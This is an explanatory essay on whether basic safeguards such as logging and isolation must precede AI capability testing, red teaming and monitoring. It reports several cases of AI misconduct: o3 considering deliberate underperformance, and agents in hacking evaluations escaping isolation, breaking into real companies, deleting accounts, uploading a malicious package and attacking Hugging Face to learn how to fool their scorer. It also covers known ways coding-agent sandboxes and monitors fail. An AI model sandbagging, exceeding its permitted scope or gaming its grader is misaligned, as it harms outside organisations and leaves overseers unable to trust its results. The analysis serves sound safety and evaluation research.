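# Does the Order in Which AI Safety Practices Are Adopted Matter for Real Assurance?

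## What assurance means and what counts as a basic or an advanced safeguard

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence rely on safeguards, meaning practices that prevent, detect or limit harm from an AI system. Some come from ordinary computer security, such as keeping logs, restricting access and recording which version of a system is running. Others deal with how AI models behave, such as testing for dangerous capabilities, deliberately trying to make a model misbehave, and automatically monitoring a model in use. An organisation can start testing before its logs and access controls are reliable, and people disagree about whether that matters. Early test results may inspire too much confidence, but testing may have to come first because it shows which protections a system needs.

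Suppose two developers each report that a new model passed a dangerous-capability test, meaning that it failed to do the dangerous tasks. Each model was given, say, forty tasks from an attack on a computer network and completed none. The first developer kept a full record of every run and an identifier for the exact version of the model, while the second kept only the score. Anyone who doubts the first developer can inspect the runs. The second developer can show only a score of zero, which several very different models could get.

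*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which models failed tasks for reasons other than inability. Models refuse tasks, and the grader counts the refusal as a failure. Tools break, and errors in using them can account for more than half of the failed tasks on some benchmarks. A model may also consider underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's o3, for example, reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well on physics questions and should therefore answer wrongly. A separate problem arises when a report doesn't identify the version tested. Developers keep several variants of a model, some with fewer protections against misuse than others, so the score may not describe the variant that customers get.

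### Assurance and false assurance

Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The emphasis on justification comes from systems engineering, where NATO in 2010 defined system assurance as "the justified confidence that the system functions as intended" (quoted in *System Assurance (glossary)* in SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers). In writing about AI, the word often refers to an activity instead. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the process of determining whether a system performs as expected, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* uses it for ways to measure, evaluate and communicate trustworthiness. The distinction matters because an organisation can carry out a great deal of assurance activity and still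 have little justified confidence.

Confidence also comes in degrees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels for outside audits of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. At the lower levels, an auditor takes much of what the company says on trust, while at the highest, the auditor can rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at level one and consider levels three and four not yet feasible.

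False assurance is confidence greater than the evidence supports. A developer can have false assurance even about a harmless model, if it has no good grounds for thinking the model is harmless. In an example from forensic science, *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five audits of software that US crime laboratories use to analyse DNA. All five could count as compliant with the published standard, even though the laboratories left out details that an outsider would need to verify their claims and set no limits on the software's use in light of the errors they had observed. Laboratories cite compliance with this standard to persuade judges that the software's output is reliable enough for trial. The study relied on published reports, so some laboratories may have tested more than they wrote down. When an audit lends credibility to an inadequate system,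 critics of AI audits call it audit washing. *Audit Cards* (2025) points out that selective reporting of AI evaluations can mislead in the same way, even when the testing was rigorous.

### The assurance case

Engineers in older industries justify confidence in a system with an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim about the system in a particular use and setting. When the claim concerns safety, the argument is usually called a safety case. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and carmakers and healthcare have since adopted it. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety policies.

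A case has a claim at the top, evidence at the bottom and an argument in between. For the network-attack test, the claim might be that releasing the model will give attackers no serious help, and the evidence is the score of zero. The argument then has to show that the tasks resemble real attacks, that the model tried, that its tools worked, that the grader judged correctly and that the released version is the one tested. Each of these statements needs its own support, and they are easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published sketch of a cyber safety case in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between.

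Their larger complaint is that safety cases for frontier AI mostly start at release, and reason that a system is safe because its developer looked for problems and found none. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that uneventful test flights are only one part of the argument. Safety engineers call a case that merely confirms a decision after the fact "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, is sceptical of safety cases altogether. He expects them to harm developers' reasoning and would rather developers collected evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper case *is* a way of collecting evidence about risk from the start of development. Both sides want the evidence, and some of it can come only from practices that were already running before anyone started writing a case.

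### The basic practices

Logging, access control, isolation, inventory, documentation and change control supply much of this background evidence. These six practices are basic in the sense that any well-run computing department would recognise them, whether or not it uses AI.

Logging is the automatic recording of what a system does. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide from government, independent and university evaluators, lists the contents of AI system logs as responses, tool calls, reasoning traces and metadata. A transcript is the full record of a model's inputs, reasoning, tool use and outputs in one run. Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's instructions and decision as well, because grading also goes wrong.

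Access control determines what each person or program may do. Its guiding rule, least privilege, is to give each AI agent (a system that plans and acts towards a goal, usually with software tools) only the permissions its current task needs. If every agent also has its own identity, investigators can later find out which one acted and on whose authority.

Isolation means technical limits on what a system under test can reach, for instance a sealed-off computing environment with no internet connection. These limits give testers some reason to believe that the effects of the test stayed inside and that nothing from outside, such as a published answer, got in.

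An inventory is a list of the models, agents and other systems that an organisation runs. Auditors who lack a reliable inventory face what Brundage and colleagues call the completeness problem, which is the difficulty of confirming that a company has shown them every relevant system and training run.

Documentation is the written account of what a system is and how people tested it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a reporting standard whose many items include the exact model version and the safeguards active during the test. None of the three developers gave full details of how testers drew out the model's abilities. The choice of method can change a result considerably. OpenAI's o3 and its older o1 both scored 59% on a virology test when they had to pick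 a single answer, but in the harder format that the test's makers recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The variety of possible set-ups is also growing faster than reporting practice can adapt, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI capabilities.

Change control requires people to record and review changes to a system before making them. Others can then use the record to see when an old test result no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues propose giving audit findings an explicit validity period because a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

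### The advanced practices

The advanced practices examine how a model behaves. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, and it produces a score or finding that a company can compare with a threshold.

Red teaming is a deliberate attempt by authorised people or tools to make a system fail. It produces examples of failure, such as a prompt that gets past a model's refusals or a web page whose hidden instructions an agent follows. A red team that finds nothing has shown rather little, because defences that hold against known attacks can still fail against new ones.

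Monitoring means watching a running system for signs of trouble and alerting someone who can act. Frontier developers increasingly use another AI model to do the watching. Monitoring produces alerts, but people also tend to feel reassured when there are none, which is harder to justify.

Basic safeguards can be difficult and expensive to build. Isolating a capable agent is hard, partly because an agent needs tools to be worth testing and every tool extends its reach. Bengio and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that isolation has to cover both files and network connections, since a compromised agent can use whichever one is open to escape the limits on the other. Google proposes extending protection to the hardware, so that data stay encrypted even while the processor works on them. Logging is also difficult, because a run can last thousands of steps and the agent's instructions may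 be scattered among the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider. The logs also hold sensitive user data, so they need protecting. Identifying agents is hard too when a system creates, copies and destroys them too quickly for lasting credentials to be practical. An afternoon of red teaming may well cost less than any of these safeguards, which could be one reason some organisations start with it.

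### Developers and deployers

Developers train models, and deployers build them into products or use them. Many companies do both, and a developer may use a model internally long before selling it. A company that gives someone else's model tools and turns it into an agent falls between the two. The distinction matters for the order of adoption because each party controls different practices. Bengio and colleagues divide the work for AI agents roughly as follows.

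| Practice | Developer of the model or agent | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Access control and isolation | Limits permissions to the task; checks tool requests before they run | Fits the limits to its own setting; keeps agents from excessive rights on the host machine |
| Identity and change control | Supplies the model's provenance; signals material changes such as further training | Manages credentials; renews them when the agent or model changes |
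| Logging | Builds the logging into the agent | Configures and protects the logs; sets up alerts |
| Evaluation | Builds test environments and grading methods | Sets release criteria and the agent's degree of autonomy |
| Red teaming | Attacks the model and the agent | Attacks its own tool connections, settings and outside components |

Cloud platforms are also involved, since they often supply the isolated environments. A deployer cannot keep a reliable version history for a model that its provider changes without notice. The developer may not know that a customer runs an agent with full rights on an office computer. Huawei Cloud has warned customers that if they run OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in this way, an attacker who compromises the agent gains control of the whole machine. Putting basics first therefore means different work for different companies, and a deployer has to wait for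 its supplier to provide some of the basics.

### Three meanings of "order"

People who recommend starting with the basics may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The logical claim is that the evidence from one practice presupposes another practice. If nobody can interpret a test score without a transcript, then logging is a prerequisite of the test, meaning a practice without which nobody can trust another practice's result or act on it. Analysing the argument premise by premise can support the claim, as can cases in which a missing practice made a result wrong or uncheckable. Simple probability can also quantify the loss of confidence. A sound, checkable result from an organisation without the supposed prerequisite would count heavily against the claim. Even a true logical claim constrains timing less than one might expect, because it only establishes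 what must be in place when someone relies on the result. Logging has to be on while the test runs, since a detailed transcript is hard or impossible to reconstruct later, but a proper report can wait a week if somebody noted the model version at the time.

The economic claim is that basic practices provide more safety per dollar, so an organisation with a limited budget should do them first. This could be true even if no practice depended on any other. Testing it requires data on cost and harm avoided, preferably from otherwise similar organisations, because those that invest in access control may be richer or more careful in general. Advanced practices could also turn out to provide more safety per dollar. Bengio and colleagues judge that established methods, namely prompting, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), red teaming and monitoring, could probably have prevented some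 recent AI incidents. They give no costs for these methods, so this is at most a hint about safety per dollar.

The developmental claim is that organisations that succeed adopt the basics before the advanced practices. Maturity models, which sort organisations into levels by the practices they have adopted, often imply something similar. Testing the claim requires records of when each organisation, including those that failed, adopted each practice and how it fared afterwards. A survey taken at one moment cannot provide this evidence, and neither can the layout of a guidance document. Bengio and colleagues, for example, put access control and logging under design, and evaluation and red teaming under testing, but they caution that these stages are a way of organising the material and that risk management runs through all of them.

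A stage claim is the claim that organisations should adopt practices in a fixed order, or that they naturally do. The "should" version needs logical or economic support, which a historical pattern would not provide. Companies might install logging early because the law requires it, as Article 12 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems, and that would not show whether logging was the best use of the money. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which covers twelve companies, frontier developers' policies leave it unclear whether measures against loss of control must be in place before a model approaches a critical level of capability.

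## How the evidence from one safeguard depends on another

Computer security specialists had to decide what a check is worth long before anyone tested an AI model. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to make that safe. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported the panel's view that no commercial system could do this safely. The systems had checks, but their designers had meant them to guard against accidents, and a malicious user who could write programs could get around them.

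### The reference monitor

The panel proposed building systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt to use data, a program or a device against a list of what that user may do. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the mechanism that implements it, that the system always invoke this mechanism, and that it be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that cover it completely. If users can alter the mechanism, its approvals can't be trusted. If the system suspends it for certain programs, those programs become part of the security machinery and must meet the same requirements. And nobody has grounds for certifying the system unless someone can show that the mechanism works in every case.

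One of Anderson's examples was the Honeywell HIS 635, whose hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read from a disk, a program had to call the operating system, which did the read with the memory check mostly switched off. The operating system couldn't be trusted as the monitor either, because with its supporting software it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and several teams had already broken into it.

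The memory check on the HIS 635 worked as designed, but it gave little reason to think that one user's data were safe from another. The hardware's record of refused accesses would have looked the same whether or not somebody was reading files through the operating system. A clean record is evidence of safety only if a breach would have changed it. When people can bypass or alter a check, a clean record supports no conclusion about the cases that went around it.

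*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, extends Anderson's requirements to any control that provides protection. A capability test that decides whether a company may release a model is arguably such a control. "Always invoked" then means that the company tests every version before releasing it. "Tamper-proof" means that neither the model nor an employee can change the score, and "verifiable" means that someone else can check the grading.

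Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. They concluded that access control therefore depends on a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. They also concluded that designers should be suspicious of remembered approvals, which may be wrong once someone's permissions have changed. Similarly, a test that a model passed before its latest round of training may no longer be good evidence about the model.

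Saltzer and Schroeder also explained why broken protection tends to stay broken. Ordinary users don't try improper routes, so they don't notice when one is open. Saltzer and Schroeder therefore wanted systems to refuse access unless there is a reason to permit it. When such a mechanism fails, it locks out legitimate users, who complain, and somebody fixes it. A mechanism that permits access unless it finds a reason to refuse can fail for years without a complaint. Most dangerous-capability tests work this way. The model passes unless the test finds a dangerous capability, so people can mistake a broken test's result for evidence that the model is safe.

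Today's AI agents fall well short of Anderson's requirements. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports thirteen experiments on three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When an agent's file tool refused to write a file, the same write succeeded through the command shell. When resuming a saved session, all three agents accepted a forged transcript entry as something the user had typed. One permission monitor was an AI model that received text controlled by the agent it was monitoring. The experiments tested whether each boundary held and did not measure how often attacks would succeed. Li and colleagues also checked agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and found 11 intact and 65 missing. Agents may not need all 116, so some of the 65 missing ones may not be defects. One gap bears directly on assurance, because the agent writes its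 own audit log and anyone who judges the agent by that log is trusting the agent to keep it accurately.

This is a circular dependency, and NIST's catalogue of security controls, which myctrl.tools reproduces, calls for removing such circles before anyone builds an assurance case. The remaining dependencies form a partial order, in which some practices must support others but many pairs have no fixed order. For example, a capability test may need both isolation and a record of the model version, though neither of those needs the other. The engineering argument therefore supports particular prerequisites for particular results, but not a rule that every basic practice must come before every advanced one.

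Most organisations have never met the full standard. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege had become a staple of security practice while simplicity and complete mediation had "failed to thrive". The reference monitor is still in NIST's catalogue, but according to csf.tools' *AC-25* it is not in any of the baselines, the sets of controls that NIST selects for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. The requirements may be too strict to be of much use. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, and Anderson's panel wanted certification of an unusually strong kind, against an attacker who needs to find only one flaw. Anderson wrote that by this standard, when a "tiger team" (an early name for a red team) fails to break in, the system's security is unknown. That seems too harsh for an AI test that works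 most of the time, because passing such a test lowers the chance that the model is unsafe by an amount that can be worked out with simple arithmetic.

### What silent faults do to a test result

Take a made-up example in which 20% of models are unsafe, and a test flags 90% of unsafe models and passes 95% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 are unsafe, and 20 of those pass. Of the 800 safe models, 760 pass. The chance that a model is unsafe therefore falls from 20% before the test to 20/780, or about 2.6%, after a pass.

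Now suppose that 40% of the runs are silently broken, for example because a tool doesn't load, and that every model in a broken run passes. Of the 200 unsafe models, 80 pass because their runs are broken and 12 pass because a working test misses them, for a total of 92. Of the 800 safe models, 320 pass because their runs are broken and 456 pass a working test, for a total of 776. The chance that a model that passes is unsafe is now 92/868, or 10.6%.

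The developer could improve the test so that it flags 99% of unsafe models. The 80 unsafe models in broken runs would still pass, but only about one of the 120 in working runs would, so the risk would fall to 9.5%. Or the developer could leave the test alone and cut the share of broken runs to 5%. Then 10 unsafe models would pass because of broken runs, 19 would pass a working test, and 762 safe models would pass, so the risk would fall to 3.7%.

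| Broken runs | Unsafe models flagged by a working test | Unsafe models that pass (of 200) | Safe models that pass (of 800) | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20 | 760 | 2.6% |
| 40% | 90% | 92 | 776 | 10.6% |
| 40% | 99% | 81.2 | 776 | 9.5% |
| 5% | 90% | 29 | 762 | 3.7% |

Let *p* be the share of models that are unsafe, *b* the share of broken runs, *s* the share of unsafe models that a working test flags and *c* the share of safe models that it passes. An unsafe model passes with probability *u* = *b* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*), and a safe one with probability *v* = *b* + (1 − *b*)*c*. The probability that a passing model is unsafe is *pu* / (*pu* + (1 − *p*)*v*). With 40% of runs broken, this risk is 9.3% even if the test flags every unsafe model when it works.

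A developer who doesn't know about the faults will keep believing the 2.6% figure, and the gap between it and 10.6% is false assurance. A developer who knows that 40% of runs break, but not which ones, can calculate the 10.6% and avoid misleading anyone, but the test is then much less informative.

Knowing which runs broke is even more useful. Of the 868 passes, 468 came from working runs, where the risk is 2.6%, and 400 came from broken runs, where it is still 20%, as it was before testing. If a log can separate the two groups, the developer can use the 2.6% figure for the first group and retest the 400 models in the second, even though the test itself is no better. Without a log, the developer might get part of this benefit by requiring some positive sign that a run worked, such as the model completing an easy task in the same environment, before counting a zero as a pass.

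The example assumes that test runs break equally often for safe and unsafe models. That assumption favors the test if some models underperform on purpose. If runs break for 80% of unsafe models and 40% of safe ones, the risk after a pass rises to 17.4%, barely lower than before the test.

Choosing different numbers can also reverse the advice. Suppose a crude test flags only half of unsafe models, and 5% of runs break. A model that passes then has a 12.1% chance of being unsafe. Repairing every broken run lowers that only to 11.6%, while improving the test until it flags 90% of unsafe models lowers it to 3.7%. On this arithmetic, it is better to fix whichever part misses the most unsafe models, and a developer needs to know roughly how often runs break to tell which part that is. Estimating that rate requires records of the runs, which is a modest reason to start logging early, even if the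 set-up turns out to be fine.

### Chains, layers and substitutes

The test and its set-up form a chain, because an unsafe model gets caught only if both work. If the set-up works in 60% of runs and the test flags 90% of unsafe models in those runs, the developer catches 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of unsafe models. The better test raises this to 59%, and no test could raise it above 60%, because the weakest link sets the upper limit. Monitoring has a longer chain of the same kind, from the system someone should be watching to the person who responds.

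Some scoring schemes base the overall score on the weakest area. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) draws on experience at Google to set out 28 tests of whether a machine-learning system is ready for real use. The tests are divided equally into four sections: data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals. A team with one point for monitoring and six in each of the other sections therefore scores one, which the published scale associates with possible "serious holes in reliability".

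Breck and colleagues chose the minimum because they thought all four sections were important and wanted teams to work on each. This reason is about incentives, and it is weaker than the claim that poor monitoring makes the model tests untrustworthy. They acknowledged the drawback that the score reflects less of what individuals do, since adding a test outside the weakest section doesn't change it. They compared scores with people's impressions of Google's internal systems and found that the two mostly agreed, but they didn't show that systems with higher scores failed less often.

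One of the 28 tests does depend on a basic practice in the stronger sense. A model's inputs sometimes differ between training and live use because separate code computes them. To detect the difference, a team has to log a sample of real traffic. Breck and colleagues interviewed 36 teams and found that this fault had caused production problems for many of them, yet the test for it was among the least used, partly because it was difficult.

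A newer scheme for AI agents, in *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026), is less strict than taking the minimum score. It combines scores by a geometric mean, which falls more sharply than an ordinary average when one score is low. Scores of 90, 90, 90 and 10, with equal weights, have an average of 70, a geometric mean of 52 and a minimum of 10. If the agent triggers a prohibited-use condition, the total stays below the threshold for review however good the other scores are. Missing evidence about compliance or governance also can't count as evidence of readiness. In effect, the scheme keeps the chain rule for a few essential items and lets the rest compensate for one another. That is probably closer to how safeguards behave, since NIST cautions against assuming that a system is exactly as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part. The parts may interact badly, or one may make up for another.

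One safeguard can make up for another when the two are layers, each able to stop the harm alone. If two barriers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. Similarly, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended locks that need two keys, held by different people, so that no single accident or betrayal opens them. They also warned against mechanisms that many users share, because a flaw in one affects all its users. NIST wants successive barriers to differ in kind, some technical and others operational or organisational.

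The earlier example shows how much a shared fault weakens the evidence from a second test. Suppose a model must pass two tests, each with 40% of its runs broken. After one pass, the risk is 10.6%. If the developer builds the two set-ups separately, so that one can break while the other works, a second pass lowers the risk to 5.3%. If both tests run in the same set-up and break together, a second pass lowers it only to 9.7%. An outsider would see two tests and two passes in either case.

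Some of the Google teams did no monitoring of their own because a larger system served their model and they expected its engineers to notice any trouble. Breck and colleagues pointed out that a small system's errors can disappear in the noise of a large one, so these teams may have been relying on a check that didn't exist. Basic practices carry the same risk on a larger scale, because if evaluation, monitoring and investigation all rely on one log, a fault in that log weakens all three. This is a good reason to get the log right early and to keep a second record somewhere else.

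When two safeguards are substitutes, an organisation needs only one and can choose the cheaper. The Air Force already had a substitute for the reference monitor. It could clear every user for the most secret material on the machine, so that there were no uncleared insiders. This was expensive, and Anderson thought that secure shared systems might cut the cost of running the Air Force's classified computers by 20 to 40%. Another option was to let users submit queries but not write programs, so that a much simpler check was enough. Substitutes are seldom perfect. NIST ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective: designing it out, engineered limits, warnings to people, and finally signs, procedures and training. By that ranking, a company that relies on an alarm instead of isolation is using a less effective safeguard.

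The same practice can relate to others in more than one of these ways. Logging is a link in the chain that supports a capability test, but against a thief it works more like a layer behind access control. Whether logging has to come first depends on which purpose the organisation needs it for. In a chain, the missing link comes first because improving the other links achieves little without it. Independent layers help in either order, and with substitutes the organisation may never need both.

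### Absence and lateness

Most of this reasoning is about whether a practice is present or absent. A practice can also be adopted late, and how much the delay matters varies a great deal.

A developer that adds access control in June is protected from then on, but if it only starts keeping logs in June, it has no logs of what happened in May. It can sometimes partly make up for missing logs. If it has kept the exact model, it can repeat a capability test with logging switched on, but it can't repeat a break-in to find out what the intruder took.

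Theft shows the difference most clearly. A company can cancel a stolen password. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, a leaked military plan loses its value once the army learns of the leak and makes a new plan. But a developer cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights, the numbers the model acquires in training. Anyone with the copy and enough computing power can run the model, even if the developer adopts excellent access control the following month.

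Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer without good access control faces a 2% chance each month that somebody steals the weights. After a year, the chance that they have been stolen is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%, and no safeguard added later will lower it. A fault with the same monthly chance of taking a service offline for a day causes about a quarter of a day of expected downtime over the year, and none after someone fixes it. The delay and the monthly risk are the same in both cases, but timing matters far more for the theft because the loss is permanent.

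Detection can replace prevention when people can undo the loss. Saltzer and Schroeder discussed this as "compromise recording", using the example of a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get in but has to damage the cabinet, so the owner finds out. Saltzer and Schroeder thought the idea worked poorly in computers, where a clever intruder can erase the signs of a break-in. Relying on detection therefore assumes a record that the intruder can't alter, even when the loss is reversible.

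*Kairos* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, applies this distinction to individual actions. When an agent changes a file, the system can hold the change in a staging area and check it before making it final. An effect on somebody outside, such as a message, can't be undone once the agent sends it, so the system has to check it first. *Kairos* also argues that if violations are rare, letting the agent proceed and checking its work before committing it is more efficient than checking everything in advance. People who want to test early can use the same reasoning, because trying things first and adding controls later is often sensible if the consequences are internal and reversible.

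Anderson believed that adding security late causes a further problem, because a system whose designers ignored security at the start has little chance of becoming secure by retrofit. AI agents are now a test of that belief. According to Li and colleagues, agents acquired the functions of an operating system within about three years, while protections came late and were incomplete, because designers had treated the model as a cooperative component. Some retrofits do look practical. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) puts a reference monitor between agents and a company's cloud infrastructure without requiring anyone to redesign the agent, and the cloud rejects any change that arrives without the monitor's credentials. But the monitor doesn't change what happens inside the agent, where the user's instructions and the text of a web page still reach the same model, and whatever the model does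 carries the user's full authority.

Irreversibility is therefore a reason to prioritise the practices that prevent permanent losses, rather than the basic practices as a group. They need to be in place before such a loss first becomes possible. With a dangerous-capability test, that may be during the test itself, since the testers give a capable model tools and a difficult goal, so limits on what the model can send out have to be working before the first run.

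## Access control and isolation in tests of dangerous capabilities

Limits on what a model can reach matter most in tests of hacking. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag challenge, testers hide secret text on a machine and ask the model to break in and fetch it. The model may work alone for hours, with many of the tools a human attacker would use. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, each discovered that models in such tests had targeted real companies or people.

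### Why testers switch off the usual safeguards

Commercial models come with classifiers, which are automatic filters that read a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. Testers turn these filters off for hacking tests because the results would otherwise mostly measure the filters. OpenAI, for instance, runs hacking tests without the filters to estimate the most a model could do, and uses the results to design the protections for release.

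A hacking test also looks like real hacking to a classifier. When Anthropic ran its newer classifiers on the records of three tests that had gone wrong, the classifiers triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), apparently because the instructions described an attack. If the classifiers had been on during the tests, they would have ended them soon after they started.

Switching off these safeguards removes the layer most likely to stop a model that acts outside its task. Anthropic's classifiers would have blocked all three of those incidents. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that running its models with the instructions and software of its commercial products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task more than a hundredfold. Without these layers, the only remaining protections are the test's isolation and the model's own restraint, and nobody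 yet knows how much restraint the model has.

Isolation protects the score as well as the outside world. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, found when they reviewed OpenAI's incident. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answer to any task without solving it as intended. They attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. If they had fooled it, their scores would have been poor evidence of the skill the test was meant to measure. The scores would probably have been too high, which at least errs on the side of caution, but the belief that the test was contained gave false assurance.

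### Anthropic: a connection that nobody had checked

OpenAI announced its incident on 21 July. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began reviewing old transcripts for similar cases on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In six of them, which made up three incidents, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations.

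All six runs involved test environments from Irregular, a company that creates and helps run such tests. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew, and neither had properly checked.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get what it needed from its assigned target and came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted a user's account.

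Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that most people use to install Python software. The package was available for less than an hour, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that scan new packages. One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter the firm's live database.

In the third incident, an internal research model's target shut down automatically partway through the exercise. The model scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after recognising that the company was real.

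The earliest of these incidents happened in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had detected anything.

Anthropic said the two companies could have prevented the incidents or found them sooner by checking every route to the internet before the tests began, watching the logs live, and reviewing transcripts or network records more thoroughly afterwards. The first measure is a very basic safeguard. In its simplest form, someone tries to reach an outside address from each machine in the exercise, which has to include the target machines because the research model reached the internet through them.

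Waiting to see whether models misbehave is a poor replacement for this check. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If such runs were spread evenly, a trial of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of including at least one, so most trials would have looked like evidence that the environment was sealed. But the runs were clustered, with four of the six in a single exercise, so trials of most other exercises would have been even less likely to include one.

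Telling a model which systems it may access is also less reliable than blocking access to the rest. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next move, and 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. The original runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start might well have lost its effect. These replays began in the middle of a run that had already gone wrong, which may make instructions look less effective than they are. Opus 4.7 responded better, and a forceful note saying that access was prohibited ended its contact with the real company in every replay. But none of the original prompts said which systems were off limits. They said only that there was no internet access, which was false and gave the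 models a reason to treat whatever they found as part of the exercise.

The July count was too low. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a batch of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One run contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software kept the run going. It tried to give up seven more times. Between those attempts, it gained control of an outsider's machine, changed the settings and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training and found nothing else as serious. The total is now seven runs in four incidents.

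Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values or judgement, but by September it had concluded that the models interpreted the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the results of its own actions one at a time, it judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, it had clearly said so for about 1% of its actions. Anthropic still believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

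The case is strong evidence for the logical claim about order. Two experienced companies were confident that their tests were sealed because of an assumption about settings that they could have disproved with one attempt to connect. Scientific American reports that Meta had a similar accident, in which a testing error gave a model internet access and the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

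Anthropic did not skip basic security measures, though. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a large security drive that began in early April. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, reduced standing access to sensitive systems and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The drive missed evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. Isolation has to be in place for the particular test, because an assessor could have marked it as adopted on a company-wide checklist while models without their usual filters were running on connected machines elsewhere.

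### OpenAI: isolation that failed, and warnings that did not stop the tests

OpenAI isolated each run in its own container, a walled-off computing environment, and the hacking tests had no direct internet access. The agents still had to install software, so they got it from an internal package service. Many jobs in OpenAI's research environment used the same credential to log in to that service.

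| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training runs begin leaving one another notes in the package service | None recorded |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet; around this time an internal team sees notes and forbidden internet access | The activity continues |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and responders trace the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
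| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity; responders find that agents had administrator-level control of it | OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it, blocks the known routes and removes the shared credential from new jobs |
| 7 July | | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
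| 19–20 July | An alert points to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stops the tests and finds the link to Hugging Face |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production dataset workers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used an account on another service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that they could read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. The alert on 19 July concerned this internal activity, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore discovered the more serious break-in partly by luck, a week after it ended.

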